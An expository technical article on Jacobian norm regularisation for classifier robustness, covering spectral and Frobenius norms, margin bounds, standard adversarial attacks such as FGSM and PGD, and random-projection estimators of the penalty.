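# Jacobian norm regularisation for classifier robustness: margins, the Frobenius norm and random projection estimators

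## What the penalty measures and where it came from

Jacobian norm regularisation is a method for training classifiers, usually neural networks, so that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty on the size of the network's derivatives with respect to its input. Researchers have used the method for better accuracy on new data and for robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person may not notice, but that the classifier gets wrong.

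### The Jacobian and its two norms

A classifier with C classes takes as input a vector x of d numbers. For a 28-by-28 greyscale image, d is 784. The network computes a vector of C scores, z = f(x), called logits, and predicts the class with the largest logit. A final softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, without changing their order, so the predicted class is also the most probable one.

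Now add a small change e to the input. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+e) = f(x) + J(x)\,e + O(\|e\|^2), \qquad J_{k,i}(x) = \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The matrix J(x) is the input-outputJacobian, with C rows and d columns, and row k is the gradient of logit k with respect to the input. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) starts from this expansion. When e is small enough, the remainder is negligible and the logits move by about J(x)e. How small e must be depends on the network. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a, and such a network is linear within each of many regions of input space. The expansion is exact as long as x + e stays in the same region as x, but once it crosses into a neighbouring region, the Jacobian at x no longer describes the function.

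Two norms summarise the size of J. The spectral norm, $\|J\|_2$, is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector, so it describes the worst direction for e. The Frobenius norm, $\|J\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and describes an average over directions. If the entries of e are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared shift of the logits is, to first order, $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$.

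Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, give the relation between them:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}(J)}\,\|J\|_F^2 \;\le\; \|J\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|J\|_F^2 .$$

The rank of J is at most C, so the Frobenius norm exceeds the spectral norm by a factor of at most √C, which is about 3.2 for ten classes and 32 for a thousand. Suppose every row of J has length 1, so that the Frobenius norm is √C. The spectral norm is also √C if all the rows point the same way, but only 1 if they are at right angles to one another. A penalty on the Frobenius norm is the same in both cases, although the worst-case shift is √C times larger in the first.

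The penalty uses the Frobenius norm mostly for convenience. According to the analysis by Sokolić and colleagues, the spectral norm should be small, but computing its gradient requires a singular value decomposition for every training example, so they propose the Frobenius norm as a surrogate that takes less computation. Hoffman and colleagues add that the Frobenius norm can be written as a trace, which makes a fast random estimate possible.

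### Margins and attacks

A shift in the logits matters to the label only if it lets another class overtake the correct one. The score gap is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is right. (Sokolić and colleagues use a close relative, which they call the score: the same difference taken on the softmax outputs and multiplied by √2.)

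The classification margin of a correctly classified example x is the radius of the largest ball around x in input space inside which the predicted label stays the same. It is easy to confuse with the score gap, the difference between the largest logit and the second largest, because ordinary training increases the gap and people often hope that the margin grows with it. But multiplying every logit by ten makes the gap ten times larger without changing the margin.

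Any such distance depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation e. The ℓ2 norm of e is its Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is its largest entry in absolute value, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once. On a 784-pixel image, such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of 28ε, so the same numerical limit allows very different perturbations under the two norms.

The simplest attack that matters here is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

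$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as an attack designed for the ℓ∞ distance and to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works. Iterative versions take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each, and keep the total change within the same ε. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which projects the perturbed input back onto the set of allowed inputs after every step.

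Adversarial training uses such attacks during learning. In its early form the trainer adds perturbed inputs, with their correct labels, to the training set. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) casts it as a problem with two levels, in which the network's parameters θ minimise the loss at the worst allowed perturbation δ of each input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \Big].$$

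In practice, each training step runs an attack to find a δ that raises the loss, then makes an ordinary gradient update at x + δ. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is continuously differentiable and δ is a true maximiser. However, the loss of a ReLU network is not continuously differentiable, and an attack with a limited number of steps may not find a true maximiser.

Evaluations usually report clean accuracy, the share of test examples the classifier gets right without an attack, and robust accuracy, the share it gets right under a stated attack. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient of the loss, so a network with uninformative gradients can withstand them even when misclassified points lie close to the test examples. This measurement failure is called gradient masking, and it is an obvious concern for any method that works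 by shrinking gradients.

### The joint loss, and why it is weight decay in a linear model

Hoffman and colleagues train on small batches B of examples and minimise

$$L_{\text{joint}}(\theta) = L_{\text{bare}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \|J(x)\|_F^2 .$$

Here $L_{\text{bare}}$ is the ordinary loss on the batch plus any other regulariser already in use, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The second term does not contain the label y. To minimise the penalty by gradient descent, a program must differentiate first with respect to the input, to get J, and then with respect to the parameters. That second pass through the network gave the technique its older name, double backpropagation. Computing the penalty exactly takes one such calculation for each of the C classes, which requires a lot of computation when C is large.

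For a linear classifier f(x) = Wx + b, the Jacobian is the weight matrix W at every input. Averaging over the batch therefore has no effect, and the penalty is (λ/2)‖W‖²_F, which is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. This is weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, one of the oldest regularisers for neural networks.

In a nonlinear network, large weights do not always go with large first derivatives, nor small weights with small ones, as Flake and Pearlmutter point out in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*. For example, a single unit that computes tanh(wx) with w = 10 has a derivative of 10 at x = 0, but at x = 1 the unit has saturated and the derivative is below one ten-millionth. Weight decay penalises w equally in both cases, whereas the Jacobian penalty depends on where the training examples lie.

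A weakness of the penalty is that it measures slopes only at the training points, so in principle a function could be flat at each of them and steep in between. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) raise this objection themselves in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* and treat whether gradient descent ever finds such solutions as an empirical question.

Varga and colleagues note that, in a ReLU network, the Jacobian does not depend on the biases within a region where the same units are active, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the biases is zero there. The penalty jumps when a change in the weights switches a unit on or off. They report no training problems that they could trace to these jumps, although discontinuous losses can make optimisation harder.

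### Four penalties under similar names

Papers in this area use the terms "gradient regularisation", "Jacobian regularisation" and "double backpropagation" loosely, although the penalties differ in what they differentiate. In the table, y is the correct label written as a vector with a single 1, and $h_j$ is the output of layer j.

| Differentiated quantity | Penalty at one example | Names in use |
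|---|---|---|
| Loss | $\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 = \|J^\top (p-y)\|_2^2$ | loss-gradient penalty, double backpropagation, DataGrad, input gradient regularisation |
| Softmax probabilities | $\|(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)\,J\|_F^2$ | JacReg |
| Logits | $\|J\|_F^2$ | Jacobian penalty, FrobReg |
| Each layer's output, with respect to that layer's input | $\sum_j \lambda_j \,\|\partial h_j / \partial h_{j-1}\|_F$ | layer-wise contractive penalty |

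For the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the logits is p − y, so the formula in the first row follows from the chain rule. Varga and colleagues interpret this as projecting the logit Jacobian onto one vector, the network's current error. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, gives one general expression for the first three rows, a function of $J_{\text{out}}^\top v$, where $J_{\text{out}}$ is the Jacobian of whichever output the penalty concerns. The loss-gradient penalty uses a single v. The two Frobenius penalties sum C terms, one for each unit vector, so they take C times as much computation.

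The first three can differ widely. For two classes whose logit gradients have length 2.5 and point in opposite directions, ‖J‖²_F is 12.5 whatever the network predicts. If the network is undecided, with p = (0.5, 0.5), the loss-gradient penalty is 6.25 and the softmax penalty is about 3.1. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, these fall to 0.0025 and 0.0049. Once the network is confidently right about an example, the loss and softmax penalties therefore have almost no effect on it, while the logit penalty still applies at full strength. Varga and colleagues prefer the logits for the related reason that the softmax can shrink the gradients that training needs.

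The logit penalty has its own flaw, because it penalises changes that raise or lower all logits by the same amount, even though these affect neither the probabilities nor the label.

Of the related penalties, the layer-wise penalty is the least closely tied to the norm of J. By the chain rule, J is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so its norm is at most the product of their norms. This bound can be far too high. If one layer amplifies a direction tenfold and the next layer discards that direction, the amplification never reaches the logits, but the layer-wise penalty still counts it.

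### Lineage

Drucker and Le Cun introduced double backpropagation in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991) and followed it with a journal article, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). They wanted to improve generalisation by making the output insensitive to small changes in an input pattern. The term they added was the squared norm of the gradient of the error, shown in the first row of the table. They had to derive the gradients by hand, and according to Varga and colleagues, this and slow hardware limited their experiments to networks with two hidden layers.

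In 1999 Flake and Pearlmutter published J-prop, an algorithm for computing the exact weight gradient of expressions such as ½‖Jᵀu − a‖², where the user chooses the vectors u and a. It takes a constant multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient. Double backpropagation and the product of the Jacobian with a random vector are both special cases, although nobody seems to have used the random product for classifiers until much later. The contractive autoencoder of 2011, a network that learns compressed codes for its inputs, also uses a Jacobian penalty, applied to the code.

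Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, applied that penalty to classifiers to make them robust to adversarial examples. They had first tried to clean perturbed images with a separate autoencoder, but found that an attacker could fool the combined system with even smaller perturbations. They concluded that the classifier itself had to learn the invariance. Ideally, their Deep Contractive Network would penalise the derivative of the final output with respect to the input, but they judged that this required too much computation and trained with the layer-wise version instead.

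Sokolić and colleagues returned to the full input-output Jacobian, taken after the softmax, and derived the penalty from a margin-based bound on generalisation error. They computed it exactly for smaller networks. For larger ones they used a "per-layer" penalty, which differs from Gu and Rigazio's similarly named one. For each example, it picks one output of the whole network at random, a crude form of random projection, and penalises the gradient of that output with respect to the input of a given layer.

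Varga and colleagues made the projection explicit in SpectReg, which multiplies the logits by a random Gaussian vector and penalises the squared gradient of the result. This needs one extra gradient computation, while the exact penalty needs C. They developed the idea independently, found the earlier work afterwards, and complained with some justification that the papers hardly cite one another. They were interested in accuracy on small training sets rather than attacks.

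*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) again addresses attacks, but adds the logit penalty only in a second phase, after normal training. The method can therefore also be applied to networks that others have already trained. Its loss takes the square root of the summed squares over all examples, whereas Hoffman and colleagues omit the root. With the root, the penalty's gradient does not shrink along with the norm as it does for the squared penalty, so a value of λ from one paper is a poor guide to the right value for the other.

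Hoffman and colleagues apply the penalty throughout training and estimate it with random projections, as Varga and colleagues had done. They also analyse the estimator's error, which Varga and colleagues did not do, and test the trained networks against random noise and adversarial attacks.

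## Proofs that connect the Jacobian norm to the margin

A small Jacobian makes the logits change slowly as the input moves. The margin, which is how far the input can move before the label changes, also depends on the gap between the logits. It is roughly that gap divided by its slope. This is exact for a linear model, but for a network whose slope varies with the input, it becomes a bound that holds only under certain conditions.

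### The distance formula

Suppose that f is linear, so that f(x + e) = z + Je for every perturbation e, however large. Let $J_y$ be the row of J for the correct class y, and $J_c$ the row for some other class c. Class c draws level with y when

$$(z_y - z_c) + (J_y - J_c)\cdot e = 0 .$$

The first bracket is positive, so e has to bring the difference down. A step of length 1 lowers it by at most $\|J_y - J_c\|_2$, and only if the step points directly against $J_y - J_c$. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary with class c therefore has length

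$$\frac{z_y - z_c}{\|J_y - J_c\|_2},$$

and the margin is the smallest of these distances over all the other classes. The same formula lies behind the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that maximises the margin. For two classes, Guo and Zhang (2021), in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, write it as |f(x)|/‖w‖, where f(x) = w·x + b is a single score whose sign decides the label.

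The Jacobian penalty contains $\|J\|_F$ and not the differences between rows. To connect the two, let u be the vector with 1 in position y, −1 in position c and 0 elsewhere. Its length is √2, and $J_y - J_c = J^\top u$, so

$$\|J_y - J_c\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\|J\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\|J\|_F .$$

The margin is therefore at least the score gap divided by the product of √2 and either norm. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) contains the same step and then replaces the spectral norm of J with the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which is at least as large.

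In an example with three classes and two input components, the logits are (3, 1, 0), the first class is correct, and the rows of J are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The gap between the top two logits is 2. The first two rows differ by (2, −1), which has length √5, so the boundary with the second class is 2/√5 ≈ 0.894 away. The boundary with the third class is 3/√5 ≈ 1.342 away, so the margin is 0.894. The perturbation that reaches the nearer boundary is (−0.8, 0.4), which brings the top two logits to 1.4 each. The spectral norm of J is 2 and the Frobenius norm is √6, which give lower bounds on the margin of 0.707 and 0.577. Both bounds hold, but the Frobenius bound is about a third below the margin.

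When the perturbation is limited in ℓ∞ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $J_y - J_c$ replaces its Euclidean length, and the distance in the example is 2/3. With d input components, an ℓ2 guarantee of m gives an ℓ∞ guarantee of only m/√d. The theorems below all use the ℓ2 norm.

### A smaller norm with the same margin

Halving every logit and every row in the example lowers the penalty from 6 to 1.5, but it halves both the gap and the slopes, so the boundary does not move. A network can do this by halving the weights and biases of its last layer, so a lower Jacobian norm is not by itself evidence of a larger margin. Hoffman and colleagues argue that the penalty makes predictions vary less under perturbation and that decision cells, the regions of input space that share a label, therefore grow on average. That follows only if the gap shrinks by a smaller factor than the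 slopes do.

As Guo and Zhang describe it, an SVM minimises ‖w‖ while keeping the score of every training example at least 1 on the correct side. Halving w would violate this constraint, so the SVM can reduce the norm only by moving the boundary farther from the nearest training examples.

A network with a Jacobian penalty has no such constraint, only the cross-entropy loss, which rises when the gap shrinks. In the example, halving the logits and Jacobian rows raises the cross-entropy from 0.170 to 0.464. With λ = 0.01, the value that Hoffman and colleagues use on the MNIST digits, the penalty term falls only from 0.03 to 0.0075, so the joint loss rises. If training could change only the common scale of the logits and rows, the joint loss would be lowest at about 1.6 times the original scale for λ = 0.01, and at about 0.22 times for λ = 1. The margin would be 0.894 in both cases. It grows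 only if training also finds a different function, one with gentler slopes for the same gap.

Cross-entropy without any penalty also increases the margin, but very slowly. Guo and Zhang cite proofs that linear networks converge to the maximum-margin solution on separable data at a rate of about 1/log t after t steps, which is too slow to reach that solution in practice. They also describe a more direct method by Elsayed and colleagues, which maximises the ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. Rescaling f does not change this ratio.

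Adding one vector v to every row also leaves the margin unchanged, because v cancels from $J_y - J_c$. With v = (0, 3) the rows become (2, 3), (0, 4) and (0, 2). Increasing the second input component now raises all three logits, but the differences between them change exactly as before. The penalty still rises from 6 to 33. Subtracting the average row, (2/3, 0), from the original rows lowers the penalty to 4.67 and improves both bounds.

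| Version of the example | Penalty | True margin | Spectral bound | Frobenius bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.577 |
| All logits and rows halved | 1.5 | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.577 |
| (0, 3) added to every row | 33 | 0.894 | 0.257 | 0.246 |
| Average row subtracted | 4.67 | 0.894 | 0.866 | 0.655 |

A network can always make the rows of its Jacobian sum to zero by subtracting the mean logit from every logit, which changes no probability. The penalty then equals 1/C times the sum of $\|J_i - J_j\|_2^2$ over all pairs of classes, so it consists of the same differences that determine the margin. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) instead started from the margin bound in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They proved lower bounds on the size of the perturbation needed to change each input's label, and based Cross-Lipschitz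 regularisation on that analysis.

### The margin theorem for nonlinear networks

Sokolić and colleagues extend the bound to networks whose Jacobian varies. For a training example $s_i = (x_i, y_i)$, their score is √2 times the gap between the correct class's output and the largest other output:

$$o(s_i) = \sqrt2\,\Big(f_{y_i}(x_i) - \max_{k\ne y_i} f_k(x_i)\Big).$$

Here f is the softmax output, but they add that their results also hold when the last layer is linear, in which case f is the logits. Their theorem, as printed, is that if $o(s_i) > 0$, the classification margin $\gamma^d(s_i)$ satisfies

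$$\gamma^d(s_i) \;\ge\; \frac{o(s_i)}{\sup_{x:\|x-x_i\|_2\le\gamma^d(s_i)}\|J(x)\|_2} \;\ge\; \frac{o(s_i)}{\sup_{x\in \mathrm{conv}(\mathcal X)}\|J(x)\|_2} \;\ge\; \frac{o(s_i)}{\prod_l\|W_l\|_2} \;\ge\; \frac{o(s_i)}{\prod_l\|W_l\|_F}.$$

Here sup means the largest value over the stated set, conv(𝒳) is the convex hull of the input space, and the $W_l$ are the weight matrices of the layers.

The proof replaces the Taylor expansion with an exact identity. Along the straight line from x to x′,

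$$f(x') - f(x) = \Big[\int_0^1 J\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)\,dt\Big](x'-x),$$

so the average Jacobian on the line does the work that J(x) did in the linear model. Let x′ be the nearest boundary point, where some class c ties with y. On the way there, the difference between the two logits falls from at least the score gap to zero. It cannot fall by more than √2 times the largest spectral norm on the line times the length of the line. Rearranging gives a margin of at least the gap divided by √2 times that norm.

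The constant in the printed theorem does not agree with this. In the worked example the printed score is 2√2 ≈ 2.83 and the spectral norm is 2 everywhere, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 1.414 on a margin that is only 0.894. The mistake is in the proof, which multiplies the outputs by a vector with √2 for the correct class and −√2 for the other, and takes the vector's length to be 1 when it is 2. With 1/√2 in place of √2, the theorem holds and gives a bound of 0.707 for the example. Sokolić and colleagues make a similar slip when they turn the theorem into a condition for reaching a target margin γ. They require the spectral norm to stay below γ·o, which would allow a steeper network for a larger target margin, whereas the theorem implies a limit of o/γ.

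Neither slip affects the main idea, which is that the slope matters along the whole path to the boundary. The Jacobian at x governs only the very start of that path. But the ball in the theorem has the unknown margin as its radius, so nobody can compute the first bound directly, and Sokolić and colleagues offer it as a rationale for regularisation and not as a certificate. A usable version fixes a radius r in advance. If $L_r$ is the largest spectral norm within distance r of x, then

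$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; \min\Big(r,\; \frac{\text{score gap}}{\sqrt2\,L_r}\Big),$$

because either the boundary lies outside the ball or the whole path to it lies inside.

$L_r$ is hard to find, so one option is to use a constant that holds everywhere. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) explains that if a classifier is L-Lipschitz, meaning its output never moves more than L times as far as its input, then its output margin implies a robustness guarantee. For ReLU networks, the product of the layers' spectral norms is such an L, though often a very loose one. The product of Frobenius norms is looser still. For four square layers of width 784 with orthonormal rows, the spectral product is 1 and the Frobenius product is 614,656.

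The largest slope can also be estimated by sampling, as the robustness score CLEVER does with gradients at many randomly perturbed copies of the input. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and showed that gradient masking can make the score too high. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) defends the score, arguing that it uses logits, which do not saturate, and samples widely enough that it will probably leave a region of masked gradients. It accepts that staircase functions remain a difficulty, for example when a defence rounds pixel values to fewer bits. Sampling can also miss steep parts of continuous functions. If the only steep part takes up a millionth of the sampled region, a thousand random gradients have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it.

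### From margins to generalisation error

Sokolić and colleagues wanted the margin theorem mainly for a bound on generalisation error, the absolute difference between a classifier's error rate on its training examples and its expected error rate on new ones. They use a framework by Xu and Mannor. Divide the space of labelled inputs into K cells, such that whenever a training example and another example share a cell, the classifier is right about both or wrong about both. Then, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of m training examples,

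$$\mathrm{GE} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2K\log 2 + 2\log(1/\eta)}{m}} .$$

A margin supplies the cells. Suppose that every training example has a margin greater than γ. Cover the input space with balls of radius γ/2, and split each ball by true label. Any two inputs in one ball are at most γ apart, so an input that shares a cell with a training example receives the same, correct label. K is then C times the covering number, which is the smallest number of balls of radius γ/2 that cover the input space. If the inputs lie on a regular k-dimensional surface, at most $(A/\rho)^k$ balls of radius ρ are enough, where A is a constant of the surface, and the bound becomes

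$$\mathrm{GE} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\log 2\cdot C\cdot 2^{k+1}A^k}{\gamma^k\,m}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\eta)}{m}} .$$

This formula contains neither the network's depth nor its number of weights. Sokolić and colleagues contrast it with an earlier bound for ReLU networks that doubles with every added layer, even when the product of the layers' Frobenius norms stays fixed. Doubling the margin divides the first term by $2^{k/2}$, or 32 for k = 10.

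The same exponent makes the bound weak in practice. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if its first term is below 1. With ten classes, k = 10 and γ = A, this requires more than about 14,000 training examples. Halving γ raises the requirement to about 14.5 million. The wrong constant in the margin theorem therefore matters, because correcting it halves the γ that the theorem guarantees.

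The condition on γ must also hold for every training example, so the bound does not apply if even one is misclassified. The bound concerns accuracy on new, unperturbed inputs. Robustness at a new input follows only if the input is at a distance a < γ from a training example, in which case it keeps its predicted label within a radius of γ − a.

### Zero penalty and a tiny margin

The margin theorem involves slopes over a region, which the penalty does not measure. One input dimension is enough for the kind of function that Varga and colleagues worried about, flat at the training example and steep beside it. Let a two-class network have the logits g(x)/2 and −g(x)/2, with a training example of the first class at x = 0, and

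$$g(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\max(0,\; x-\tau), \qquad \tau > 0 .$$

A single ReLU unit can produce this function. It is flat up to x = τ, so the penalty at the training example is zero. Beyond τ it falls with slope −1/τ and reaches zero at x = 2τ, where the label changes. The margin is therefore 2τ, which can be arbitrarily small. A linear classifier with g(x) = 1 − x has a penalty of 1/2 and a margin of 1. For τ = 0.01, the ReLU function has a lower penalty than the linear classifier but a margin one-fiftieth as large.

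At x = 0, the distance formula gives an infinite distance. The corrected margin theorem still holds because its ball reaches into the steep part, where the largest spectral norm is 1/(√2τ). This gives a lower bound of τ, half the true margin. Slopes at the training examples can be unrepresentative in trained networks too. In networks with normalised weights and no Jacobian penalty, Sokolić and colleagues found that the largest spectral norm fell with depth on the training set and rose with depth on the test set.

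### Jacobians that align with the input

In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) derive which Jacobian would be best at each training example. They write the output at x as $f(x) = J_x x + b_x$, where the offset $b_x$ is the remainder after the linear part. They call a classifier normal-aligned if at every training example $J_{x_i} = c_i x_i^\top$ for some vector $c_i$. Every row of the Jacobian is then a multiple of the input, so the matrix has rank one and, to first order, the logits respond only to movement along $x_i$.

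Their Theorem 1 assumes a loss that is convex, non-negative and differentiable, and data that are "sparse" in a sense explained below. Among classifiers that satisfy

$$\|J_{x_i}\|_F^2 + \|b_{x_i}\|_2^2 \le \alpha$$

at every training example, the one with the lowest training loss is normal-aligned, and $c_i$ depends only on the label and on the length of $x_i$. To see why, split a row of the Jacobian into a part along x and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along x contributes to $J_x x$, but both parts count towards the norm, so under a fixed budget the perpendicular part is wasted. The formal proof uses Lagrange multipliers. It treats the offset as one more column of the Jacobian, acting on an extra input that always equals 1, and this gives $b_{x_i} = c_i$.

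For cross-entropy, the row of the correct class is a positive multiple of $x_i$ and the other rows all equal the same negative multiple, so the rows sum to zero. None of the norm at this optimum therefore comes from changes common to all logits. The matrix also has rank one, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal, and penalising the Frobenius norm, which is easier to compute, is as effective there as penalising the spectral norm.

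Theorem 2 concerns robustness. Walker and colleagues define local robustness at x as the distance at which the affine map $z \mapsto J_x z + b_x$ changes its label. They compare all affine maps that classify x correctly and satisfy

$$\frac{|b_y - b_c|}{\|J_y - J_c\|_2} \le \kappa \quad \text{for every other class } c,$$

where κ is a fixed cap (they call it λ). The theorem is that the classifier from Theorem 1 has the greatest local robustness in this set at every training example. The proof uses the distance formula. The logit difference at x is $(J_y - J_c)\cdot x + b_y - b_c$, so the distance to any boundary is at most ‖x‖ + κ. Equality requires $J_y - J_c$ to be parallel to x and the offset ratio to equal κ exactly.

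That last requirement leaves a gap in the argument. The solution from Theorem 1 has an offset ratio of 1/‖x‖, so it attains the maximum only if κ = 1/‖x‖. For a larger κ, other maps are more robust, and for a smaller κ, the solution is not in the set. The theorem does hold for a model without offsets, because all logits are then equal at the origin. No map can therefore have a local robustness above ‖x‖, and the aligned map attains this bound.

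The sparsity assumption depends on the family of classifiers as well as on the data. The family must contain normal-aligned members whose loss at any one training example can change without changing the loss at the others. Walker and colleagues construct such a network with one ReLU unit for each training example, active only near that example. The output weights must grow as the examples get closer together. If two examples fall in the same linear region, they share a Jacobian, which cannot align with both unless the examples are parallel. On MNIST, stronger data augmentation reduced the measured alignment, so the theory fits small or discrete datasets better than image training with heavy augmentation.

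The same construction shows that alignment alone does not produce a large margin. For inputs of length 1, the unit for $x_i$ has weights $x_i$ and bias $-(1+m_i)/2$, where $m_i$ is the largest inner product between $x_i$ and any other example. The local robustness is $(1-m_i)/2$, or 0.05 when $m_i$ is 0.9, because the offset subtracts from the slope's contribution to the output. In the solution from Theorem 1, the offset adds to that contribution, and the local robustness is 2.

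Theorem 2 assumes local linearity, but it describes the linear piece around a training example as if it extended across the whole input space, so it can overstate the true margin. For example, if two training examples of different classes each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then in a model without offsets the theorem gives each a local robustness of 1. But the examples are only √2 ≈ 1.414 apart and the label has to change somewhere between them, so their true margins add up to at most 1.414 and cannot both be 1.

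Finally, the cap κ excludes Jacobians of zero. Without it, a constant function would be optimal, because its label never changes. Walker and colleagues justify the cap by weight decay, which limits the offset. If the required score gap is larger than the offsets can provide, the slopes must provide the rest. The Jacobian penalty does not limit the offsets, so if training could set slopes and offsets freely at each example, the loss and penalty together would be lowest with zero slopes and very large offsets, as in the flat function of the one-dimensional example. Walker and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MNIST digits, with weight decay and adversarial training. Zero Jacobians appeared only under large penalty weights, and performance then fell sharply.

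### What the proofs leave open about trained networks

The proof of Theorem 1 works because the problem is convex in J and b. Training instead adjusts weights that many examples share, and the loss is not convex in those weights, so gradient descent may stop at a function far from the aligned one. Walker and colleagues measured alignment as the average absolute cosine between the input and the direction in which the Jacobian stretches most, where 1 is perfect alignment. On tabular data, kernel classifiers called recursive feature machines reached 0.31, and a variant that starts closer to alignment reached 0.38. An attack changed 68.3 per cent of the variant's correct predictions, compared with 71.6 per cent for the original, but the variant was also less accurate, at 83.2 per cent compared with 84.9 per cent. The direction of the effect fits Theorem 2, but the effect is small, and these classifiers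 are not neural networks trained with the Jacobian penalty.

The penalty is also an average, whereas the generalisation bound depends on the worst training example. A low average limits how many examples can have large Jacobian norms, since at most one in a hundred can have a squared norm 100 times the average or more. But a single example can still have a very large norm. In a training set of 50,000, the average squared norm can be 1 even if one example has a norm of about 224.

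All of these bounds are lower bounds on the margin. A large score gap and gentle slopes throughout a neighbourhood imply a large margin, but steep slopes do not imply a small one, as the third row of the table shows. Ranking two trained networks by their Jacobian norms may therefore put them in the wrong order. A successful attack, by contrast, gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that fools a model, but a security guarantee needs a lower bound, as Goodfellow points out.

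## Estimating the norm with random projections

The proofs about margins take the Jacobian norm as given. Training needs its value, and the gradient of that value with respect to the weights, at every step and for every example in the batch. Neural network libraries compute derivatives by backpropagation. A forward pass computes the outputs and records the intermediate results, and a backward pass then gives the derivatives of one number with respect to everything it depends on. The loss is one number, so ordinary training needs only one backward pass. By contrast, the squared Jacobian norm

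$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \|\nabla_x z_k\|_2^2$$

takes C backward passes, one for each logit. That means ten for the MNIST digits but 1,000 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Memory use grows too if the program keeps the records of all C passes until it differentiates their sum with respect to the weights.

For fully connected networks, Hoffman and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the penalty's gradient, which they call cyclopropagation. It uses no random numbers, but it carries a matrix with C rows or columns through the layers, so the computation still grows with C. Random projection avoids this growth by replacing the C separate gradients with the gradient of one random mixture of the logits. The estimate from a single draw is almost never exact, but it is correct on average.

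### Why the estimate is right on average

Let v be a row vector of C random numbers such that $\mathbb{E}[v_k^2] = 1$ for every k and $\mathbb{E}[v_k v_l] = 0$ for every pair k ≠ l. In matrix form, $\mathbb{E}[v^\top v] = I$. The product vJ is a weighted sum of the rows of J, and its squared length is

$$\|vJ\|^2 = \sum_k v_k^2\,\|J_k\|^2 + \sum_{k \ne l} v_k v_l\, (J_k \cdot J_l).$$

On average, the first sum equals the squared Frobenius norm and the second is zero. Varga and colleagues give the same proof in one line, using the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries):

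$$\mathbb{E}\,\|vJ\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(J^\top v^\top v J) = \mathrm{tr}(J^\top\, \mathbb{E}[v^\top v]\, J) = \mathrm{tr}(J^\top J) = \|J\|_F^2 .$$

They state the condition as an identity covariance matrix, which is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}[v^\top v] = I$ when v has mean zero. The proof requires only $\mathbb{E}[v^\top v] = I$, so the mean can be nonzero. For example, one of their own variants picks a single logit at random and multiplies it by √C, which satisfies this requirement even though the covariance matrix of v is not the identity.

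If v is a uniformly random unit vector, its C squared components add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/C. Then $\mathbb{E}\,\|vJ\|^2 = \|J\|_F^2 / C$, so $\|vJ\|^2$ must be multiplied by C to estimate $\|J\|_F^2$.

The program never needs to construct J. Since v does not depend on x,

$$(vJ)_i = \sum_k v_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial (v \cdot z)}{\partial x_i},$$

so vJ is the gradient of the single number v·z, and one backward pass computes it for any number of classes. Training then differentiates $\|vJ\|^2$ a second time, with respect to the weights. To see that this gradient is also right on average, write M = JJᵀ for the C-by-C matrix of inner products between the rows. The estimate is $\sum_{k,l} v_k v_l M_{kl}$, and its derivative with respect to a weight θ is

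$$\sum_{k,l} v_k v_l\, \frac{\partial M_{kl}}{\partial \theta},$$

which has the expected value $\sum_k \partial M_{kk}/\partial\theta$, the derivative of the exact penalty. This holds wherever that derivative exists, so not at the weights where a ReLU unit switches on or off.

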